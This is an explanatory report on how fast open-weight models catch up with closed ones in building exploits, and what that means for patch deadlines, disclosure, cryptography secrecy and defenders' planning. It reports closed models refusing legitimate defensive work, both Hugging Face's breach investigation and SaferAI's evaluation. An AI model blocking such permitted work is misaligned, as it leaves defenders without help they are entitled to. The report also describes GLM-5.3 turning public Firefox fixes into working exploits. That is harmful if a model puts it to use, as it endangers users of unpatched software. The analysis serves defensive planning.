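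Anthropic has since widened access too. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens Claude's safeguards for vetted security professionals, and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). That month it also enlisted 11 companies to bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems, such as the equipment that runs factories and power plants (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). These changes came six months after the first partners received Mythos Preview and six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released.

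The organisations most likely to miss out are small, poor or slow to change. In the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI and its co-signatories ask governments to help hospitals, water utilities and local authorities get capable defensive AI. They also ask for money and practical help, since many essential services lack the staff or budget to act. Without a security engineer, a water utility would gain little from access to even the best hacking model.

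### When closed models refuse to help

Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, even though it is a sizeable and skilled organisation, so it used its own copy of GLM-5.2 instead. Filters have trouble with this kind of work because an investigator who pastes in an attacker's commands can look much like an attacker.

By August, many other defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's trusted-access programme was five months old when the breach happened, but a security team in the middle of an attack has no time to apply. Brockman now advises companies to get approval in advance and practise using the model for investigations.

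The case shows that an open release can help defenders whom closed developers leave out or whose requests they refuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His objection is strongest for organisations with no one to run the model. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it could start using one much faster than most victims could.

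### Confirming and repairing flaws

Glasswing partners have found more than 10,000 flaws, but outsiders can't follow most of them, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own products without saying who or what found the problem. Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source software that it searches itself. On 2 November they stood as follows, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026):

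| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside experts reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the experts confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers published a fix | 629 |
| Flaws that Anthropic's ledger marked as fixed | 217 |

Human review is the narrowest point. Between 26 August and 2 November, reviewers checked 1,368 possible flaws, or about 20 a day. Over roughly the same period, the models added 11,813 new ones, or about 174 a day. At 20 a day, reviewing the 31,590 that were left on 2 November would take:

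31,590 ÷ 20 = 1,580 days, or 4.3 years

Reviewers can start with the most serious flaws, and many entries will turn out to be duplicates, so reviewing the useful part of the backlog could take much less time. But even a tenth of the backlog would take over five months, longer than GLM-5.3 took to follow Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has let maintainers choose to receive findings without waiting for review. Its OSS Scanner, introduced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), checks a project's code for free and sends the results straight to maintainers who sign up. By October, maintainers who had asked for all findings in bulk had received nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. Skipping review gets reports to maintainers sooner but leaves them to work out which flaws are real.

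The case of curl, a networking program, suggests that checking reported flaws can take a lot of work. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, and he had yet to decide on the other nine. False alarms therefore made up 76% of the cases he had decided, although outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked for Anthropic.

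The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's rate covers only the 17% of findings that experts reviewed, and it counts findings as valid even if they are duplicates or maintainers choose not to fix them. Curl has also been checked unusually thoroughly, so it has fewer real flaws left for a scanner to find. Exaggerated severity ratings also make it hard for maintainers to tell which reports to read first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

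VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is the most persistent critic of Anthropic's Glasswing project. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 Glasswing flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but were not yet marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that only 15 more flaws had been marked as fixed since the company's previous count in September.

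Anthropic did not reply to Poireault, but its figures partly counter the criticism. It counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, almost three times as many as the ledger marks as fixed. The counts differ because some maintainers fix a flaw without replying to the report. Nearly two thirds of the ledger's entries were also less than ten weeks old, so most maintainers had had little time to respond.

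Even by the higher figure, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Flaws reported earlier were also being fixed slowly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 2,096 reported flaws that were still waiting for a fix in early September, and the 15 fixes recorded since then would clear less than 1% of them.

Maintainers have fixed a much larger share of the flaws reported by KIberblick's scanning service, a smaller effort than Anthropic's. The service reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% have been fixed. KIberblick credits checking every flaw and attaching a proof before sending a report. The number of reports per project can't explain the difference, since KIberblick sent an average of eight and Anthropic about 7.5. But KIberblick is describing its own product, and it may have chosen projects with more responsive maintainers.

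VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number would be just as low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, so it doesn't show whether VulnCheck is right.

Z.ai has a similar backlog. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, its public ledger listed 2,436 findings on 18 August, of which Z.ai rated 1,097 high or critical. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the findings, about 2%, and was keeping the rest secret, though maintainers may already have had private reports of them. Ten days later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If that model had found the flaws, anyone with a copy could now find them again.

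### Shorter deadlines

A finder who reports a flaw privately usually sets a deadline, after which it will publish the details whether or not a fix exists. The deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers and lets users protect themselves. Anthropic has allowed 90 days, but for reports sent from 1 January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a fix comes out instead of 45.

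Anthropic's reason is that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws. Suppose that someone else has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw each month. (The figures are invented.) After three months, 73% of flaws are still private, so a 90-day deadline protects most of them. If the chance rises to 40%, the result is:

After one month: 0.6 = 60% still private

After three months: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22% still private

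At the higher rate, if a maintainer leaves flaws unfixed for 90 days, somebody else will know about most of them before the deadline. Anthropic says it is seeing more such rediscoveries but gives no rate. The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, though these may include flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

A shorter disclosure deadline doesn't increase maintainers' capacity to repair flaws, and if they miss it, attackers get the details of an unrepaired flaw. Some serious flaws had already passed the old 90-day deadline in November, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days before publication. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

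Anthropic tries to reduce the pressure by including a fix where it can and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. It will also negotiate separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocols. The new deadlines don't cover OSS Scanner's unreviewed reports.

### When a fix tells attackers where to look

Until recently, turning a published fix into an attack took skill and time, so most users could update first. Defenders can no longer safely assume this, because GLM-5.3 built exploits for six Firefox versions in an October experiment by Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model did it.

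The researchers gave the model only the information that was public when each version came out and asked it to find fixes that users didn't yet have. Mozilla describes such fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but the model still recognised which ones concerned security. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the limit was 48. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

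The cost of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in all, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

Firefox now sends out updates every week. If fixes appear in the public code at random times during the week and go out with the next update, the share that attackers can see for at least two full days is:

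5 ÷ 7 = 71%

Some fixes wait longer than a week, so the real exposure is greater. For a flaw with a published fix, defenders therefore have days instead of the months that separate closed and open models. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out and moving them through testing faster. Users also have to install the update. Moody's found that targets typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, expects AI to speed up finding and fixing flaws and considers getting the fixes installed the hard part.

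News of a flaw can also leak before a fix is released. In October, researchers using models from OpenAI and Google found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. News of these flaws leaked early. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and many people feared that attackers would exploit the flaws before site owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

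According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The quick closures may have helped, or attackers may have been slow. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with October's run of critical disclosures. But he sees reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing more flaws.

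### Findings that only the government hears

The opposite approach is to tell only a few officials. OpenAI and Anthropic took this approach in late 2026, when they told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause such research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

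In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause.

A good reason to keep such findings secret is that replacing a weak encryption method can take years. A maintainer can often repair a faulty program in a few lines, but a weakness in an encryption method may force every product that uses the method to switch to another. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and it published its first standards in 2024. Later that year, it proposed allowing until 2035 to phase out the most vulnerable older methods. If a weakness needs a replacement on that scale, publishing the details would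 help attackers long before most defenders could finish switching.

But a bank that hasn't heard about a weakness can't begin replacing the method. In the warning-time formula, the sharing delay S has ended for the government but not for the bank. The NSA's advice may also reflect mixed interests, because the agency both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, and a secret weakness can help it spy.

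The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, a pause would mostly delay the people who design replacements. In November, Anthropic gave much the same reason for shortening its deadlines, though its policy allows more time for flaws that are hard to fix.

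How long secrecy can last depends partly on how soon open models can make the same discoveries. Nobody has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cryptographic research. If the lag is similar to the one in hacking, secrecy would give defenders months, but replacing a widely used method would take years. A sensible compromise is to tell the engineers who maintain the affected standards and products before telling the public, with enough detail for them to start work. The companies' statement that there is no immediate threat makes this compromise easier, but outsiders can't check the statement without seeing the findings.

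### Comparing warning time with preparation time

For Glasswing's first partners, the internal lead I was at least 42 days and the release lag L was 143. They received the model on the day of the announcement, so the sharing delay S was the same as the internal lead:

W = 42 + 143 − 42 = 143 days

This treats GLM-5.3 as a match for Mythos Preview. Whether 143 days was enough depends on the preparation time P of each defence.

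Patching software is the fastest of the three defences compared here. If a maintainer takes all of Anthropic's old 90-day deadline to write a fix, and users then take the three months that Moody's found typical to install it, P is about 180 days. That is 37 days longer than the lag. With the new 30-day deadline, P falls to about 120 days, which is 23 days shorter than the lag. Neither figure for P includes the time needed to find and confirm the flaw. A lag of four months, the lower end of AISI's range, would also eliminate the 23-day margin. OpenBSD's fix and Firefox's weekly updates show that P can be much shorter, but many organisations will be slower than the typical one.

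Old infrastructure takes far longer to replace. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives the equipment that controls industrial processes a typical life of 10 to 15 years. If operators replace it at a steady pace, the share they can replace in 143 days is:

143 days ÷ 10 years = 4%

143 days ÷ 15 years = 3%

No plausible reduction in the sharing delay would make up the difference. Operators can instead protect equipment they can't yet replace, for example by disconnecting it from the internet or limiting who can access it. OpenAI's open letter recommends such measures wherever a repair would interrupt an essential service. These measures have a much shorter P than replacement does, and operators can take many of them without knowing about a particular flaw.

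It is uncertain both how long a biological countermeasure would take to develop and how soon open models would match closed ones in biology. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 10.7 months later, on 2 December. Vaccinating most people took many more months. If the biological lag were the same four to seven months as the cyber lag, which nobody has established, even a vaccine developed that quickly would come too late.

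CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut vaccine development time to 100 days, which would in theory fit within the four months of warning. But developers can start only when they know which pathogen they face, and they can't learn that from a finding that a model can help build biological weapons. They can use the warning time to build factories, prepare trials and stockpile protective equipment, but most of the work on the vaccine itself would still come after an outbreak begins.

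| Defence | Preparation time (P) | Warning time (W) | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, 90-day deadline | About 180 days | 143 days | No, 37 days late |
| Software patch, 30-day deadline | About 120 days | 143 days | Yes, 23 days early |
| Replacement of industrial equipment | 10 to 15 years | 143 days | No |
| New vaccine, at COVID-19 speed | 326 days | Unknown; 4 to 7 months if like cyber | Probably not |

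Anthropic's Jason Clinton has estimated that defenders face a difficult period of about 18 months. If that period began with the announcement of Mythos Preview, it would last until October 2027, more than 13 months after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

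## When a finding should set off preparation

A defender who learns that a closed model has a dangerous capability must decide how to respond before anyone knows when an open model will match it. Waiting brings better evidence but leaves less time to prepare. The right choice depends on how much the defence costs, how much harm it would prevent, and how soon an open model is expected to catch up.

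### Comparing the cost of starting with the risk of waiting

A defender should start a preparation now if:

p × B > C

Here p is the probability that open models arrive before the defence would be ready if the defender put off the decision. B is the loss that the defence would prevent in that case, and C is the cost of starting now instead of later. Starting now is worth the money if p is higher than the break-even probability, C/B.

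Suppose that a hospital is considering two measures. It could list all its systems, switch on automatic updates and get its security staff approved for trusted access to a closed model. It could also replace its old network equipment years ahead of schedule. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Lists, updates and approval | New equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting now (C) | $20,000 | $3 million |
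| Loss prevented if open models arrive early (B) | $1 million | $5 million |
| Break-even probability (C ÷ B) | 2% | 60% |
| Expected benefit if p is 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Decision if p is 10% | Start | Wait |

A finding that suggests only a 10% chance of an early arrival is weak evidence, but that chance is five times what would justify the cheap measure. Replacing the equipment would prevent a larger loss, but the hospital would be justified in paying for it only if it thought an early arrival was more likely than not.

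Someone who follows this rule will often prepare for harm that never comes, but a false alarm doesn't show that the decision to prepare was wrong. If the hospital took the cheap measure after ten such warnings and nine were false alarms, it would have spent $200,000 to prevent a loss of $1 million.

Measures that take little effort also tend to help against attackers who are already active. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* describes how OpenAI's president tried his company's agent on his personal website. The agent found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, including settings that let anyone forge email from him, and then worked on repairs for roughly an hour. Those repairs are useful even if no open model ever matches the best closed one.

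### Why an average lag is not enough

Suppose that a defence takes four months to put in place, and the hospital can start either now or in two months, when its next budget begins. Past lags average six months. A hospital that looks only at the average will wait, because the defence would be ready in month 6, just in time. But lags of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 months also average six. If each of these is equally likely, waiting is a bad bet:

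| Start | Defence ready | Chance that open models arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 4 | 20% |
| In two months | Month 6 | 60% |

The 12-month case pulls up the average without giving the hospital any extra time in the other four.

Here p is 60%, which slightly overstates the case for starting now. If the open model arrives in month 3, the hospital will be late even if it starts immediately. Starting now would cut its exposure from three months to one, so it would avoid only part of the loss. Ignoring that partial benefit would lower p to 40%.

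Unlike an average number of months, a distribution of dates can also include the chance that no developer ever publishes the weights.

### Staged triggers

A defender can decide in advance which evidence will trigger which measure, so that nobody has to argue about it under pressure. The table applies three such triggers to the events of 2026, using scores on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test. The thresholds are only illustrations, picked with hindsight.

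| Trigger | First model to meet it | Time until GLM-5.3's weights | What starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model scores 50% | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 143 days | System lists, faster updates, designs and quotes for costly work |
| An open developer's model scores 30% | Kimi K3, 16 July | 43 days | Equipment orders, hiring |
| An open developer's model scores 50% | GLM-5.3, 14 August | 14 days | Emergency updates, disconnecting what nobody can repair |

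These are launch dates, but CAISI's score for Mythos Preview did not come until July. A trigger like this works only if somebody runs the test soon after launch.

The amount of warning depends heavily on where the thresholds are set. If the middle one had been 40%, K3, which scored 32%, would have missed it, and GLM-5.3 would have set off the last two triggers on the same day. Open models can jump past an intermediate score, so later evidence may give little extra warning.

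Each measure should start at the latest trigger that still leaves time to finish it. Work that takes more than six weeks could not have waited for K3. This rule is hard to apply to slow, expensive projects, which need an early start but also strong evidence to justify the cost. Splitting them into stages partly solves the problem. The hospital can pay for designs, permits and quotes, which are cheap, at the first trigger, and order the equipment only when an open model comes closer.

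The last trigger relies on a recent habit among open developers. Florian Brand, who evaluates models, told Lambert (2026) in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* that developers increasingly offer a new model only through their own service for a few weeks before they publish the weights. A year earlier, they published everything at once, and they could do so again.

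Triggers based on a named score have an advantage over triggers based on the lag between closed and open models, because a score measures what a model can do. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are". An open model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous to the hospital whether closed models are three months ahead or thirty.

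### Were the warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-4 false alarms?

In his April essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert recalls two earlier waves of fear about open models, one when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and one when it released GPT-4 in 2023. He writes that both "came and went". He thinks people made the same two mistakes each time, treating the gap between open and closed models as fixed and turning worries about specific dangers into a case against open models in general.

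If no harm has followed a warning, the warning could have been false, early or heeded. If it was false, open models reach the level of capability that people feared and the harm never comes. If it was early, the harm comes later, with stronger models. If people heeded it, the steps they took prevented the harm.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared automated fake news and spam. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. As expected, others soon had the capability, about six months after the announcement. The feared flood of fake news didn't follow even after the release, so withholding the weights can't explain its absence. Lambert says that disinformation "had different bottlenecks". He doesn't name them, but writing false stories was probably never as hard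 as getting people to read and believe them.

So the warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm. The broader worry about fabricated media was partly early, and it came true for a different kind of model. Lambert accepts that open image generators have already crossed a red line by letting people make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent.

In Lambert's account, the fears about GPT-4 were more hypothetical, and many concerned biology. Open models had matched it by the summer of 2024, so the forecast of wider access was right, but as with GPT-2, the feared harm did not occur. Anyone can download those models, so restricted access can't explain the absence of harm. Models at GPT-4's level were probably not much use to a would-be attacker. The warning was therefore false for GPT-4, but it may still prove to have been early for its successors.

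In both cases, then, people were wrong about the damage, not about whether open models would catch up. In the decision rule, that is a reason to lower B, not p. A common way to estimate a probability from very few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no successes in two warnings, that gives:

(0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25%

If the hospital cuts B to a quarter, the expected benefit of the cheap measure falls from $100,000 to $25,000, which is still more than the measure costs. The already weak argument for replacing the equipment becomes much weaker. But two cases are a poor basis for any estimate, and Lambert himself considered the danger from Mythos "far more tangible" than the earlier ones.

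The warning about Mythos also differs because people acted on it. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws, and Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* notes that companies with access to the strongest models began issuing far more fixes, with Oracle releasing nearly 1,450 in a single month. Because of these fixes, if little harm occurs over the next year, that will be much harder to interpret than the lack of harm after GPT-2.

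### Lambert's reassessment

In the autumn, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that this would have looked like an acceleration, not a new level of risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he judged had crossed the Mythos threshold. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He added that people who expected open models to cripple digital infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

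A run of critical flaws followed in October, including some in PHP and in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. On 30 October, Lambert published "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?". He largely stands by his earlier piece, but writes "I'm nervous about it" and notes that he is not a cyber expert.

Lambert checked whether anyone had predicted catastrophe, since critics told him that nobody had. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert considers both claims exaggerated. He is less critical of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who predicted "chaos", though he says the chaos so far has been limited to companies running large digital products.

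He mainly takes back the word "fine". He now expects that the software industry will have to change how it works, at great expense, and he gives more credit to the safety researchers who had described a period of instability. He also explains why a working exploit is not yet an attack. The Firefox exploit that GLM-5.3 built, for example, does nothing until someone sets up a malicious website and a victim visits it.

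Lambert's doubts about the more dramatic language seem justified, but the release of GLM-5.3 can't support his claim about April. When its weights came out, defenders had had 143 days since the announcement of Mythos Preview, and some had used that model to fix flaws in their software. An open Mythos in April would have come before those repairs. The calm after August could equally mean that the danger was never great or that the head start worked. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

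October's events are also hard to interpret. The researchers who found the PHP flaws used closed models, so those flaws are not evidence of harm from open ones. There is more direct evidence from South Korea, where several of the largest banks suffered break-ins within a few days in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attack apparently did not centre on GLM-5.3, the open model that people were watching. Serious harm may therefore come from a model well below the capability level that set off the alarm.

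Lambert offers a usable test for future arguments by distinguishing between technology companies having to "work extra hard" and public infrastructure "actually going down". By late October, most of the evidence was of the first kind.

### The case for waiting until something happens

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes a different argument against acting early. Alexander expects open models to cause real damage, but he thinks the public would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them, so campaigning for restrictions in advance would fail and use up safety advocates' influence. He would push for early action only if waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

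Hacking fails that test, in his view, because billions of dollars in damage would provoke governments to act long before the internet collapsed. He thinks the same is probably true of bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents is zero. AI would double their effectiveness before multiplying it a thousandfold, so a small attack should come before a catastrophic one.

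Alexander names the best objection himself: attempts may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack happens in between. Suppose that someone makes a serious attempt once every five years on average, at random, and that AI goes from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold in two years. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one attempt in those two years is:

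1 − e^(−2/5) = 33%

There would be no foreshock two times out of three. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent. If they became five times as frequent, the chance of a foreshock would rise to 86%, so the estimate depends heavily on how much more frequent attempts would become, which nobody knows.

His argument is about using up political influence on bans, so it hardly applies to a hospital installing updates, which costs little and needs no political campaign. By his own test, it doesn't justify delaying vaccine factories or stockpiles of protective equipment either, because it would be too late to start building them after an attack.

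### Who gains from the alarm

Closed developers compete with open ones, so they benefit when people fear open models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter on the education site DeepLearning.AI, accuses a few leading developers of presenting open models as dangerous and their own guarded models as the defence. Gizmodo makes a related complaint about Brockman's advice to security teams, which includes buying more AI.

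Supporters of open models have interests too. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models but none is strong enough to develop its own chips, and that Hugging Face makes its money from sharing models. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) begins an unordered list of reasons people want open models with "capitalism". The list also includes science, freedom and preventing concentrated power.

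The companies don't divide neatly into two camps, either. On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups asked American policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), OpenAI signed alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, even though OpenAI sells closed models and warns about dangerous hackers. Anthropic did not sign. Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Gizmodo writes that fear of AI-built attacks reportedly led the Trump administration to force two Anthropic models off the market that summer.

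Commercial interest is a good reason to discount a developer's unsupported claims. It is a weaker reason to doubt the forecast, because the estimates of the cyber lag come largely from AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI, which don't sell models. The objection applies most to B, the size of the harm, because the public still depends heavily on what developers choose to reveal about it.

### What open models offer defenders

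Open models make some of these claims easier to check. When SaferAI tried to compare models' hacking skills, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish, according to The Next Web. Outsiders can run such a test on an open model without the developer's permission or cooperation. Lambert similarly argued in April that, while Anthropic limited Mythos to a few partners, strong open models near its level made the danger easier to assess. He thought it untenable for the world to rely on one private company's judgement about the security of essential infrastructure.

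Defenders also use open models directly, as Hugging Face did in July when closed models refused to help. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of tools as attackers, tools that only a few rich organisations would otherwise have. CEPA, a think tank, cites the July break-in to warn lawmakers that hasty rules, including reviews that delay new models, could keep defenders from getting the tools they need.

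Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that slow-moving defenders can keep up, and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A small clinic, for example, faces the new attackers without the new defence unless its suppliers use the model to protect it.

### One forecast, several policies

The programmer antirez defends open models by pointing out that they come out only after similar closed models have been on sale for some time. Anthropic used the same fact to justify its warning. People who agree about the lag can still want opposite things, because the lag affects only p. They may disagree about how much damage to expect, how much harm a restriction would do, or how much they value being able to run a model no company controls.

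Policy proposals from 2026 vary widely:

- The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to get ready. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, explains that they no longer thought anyone could keep these capabilities out of the wrong hands.
- Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, starts from AISI's lag of four to seven months and wants the United States to build safer open models of its own.
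- Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, looks to export controls, which have to work through chokepoints because developers lose control once the weights are public.
- The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that Mythos was dangerous but calls the restrictions on access excessive and probably bad for security in the long run.

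The Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want restrictions on Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In their report of 20 November, they compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. "The warning came early," they write. "The response came far too late." They also call for an American open-weight programme, so they don't oppose open models in general.

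The chairs write that the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their evidence is Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. A five-month lag is close to the assumed six and within AISI's range, but a model that far behind the frontier could now do more damage.

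Their strongest argument for restrictions is about dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That could be a good reason to limit such models even if they were years behind. But barring them from American infrastructure would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading GLM-5.3 and using it to attack that infrastructure. A hospital that obeyed the ban would have almost the same p as before and just as much reason to install its updates.
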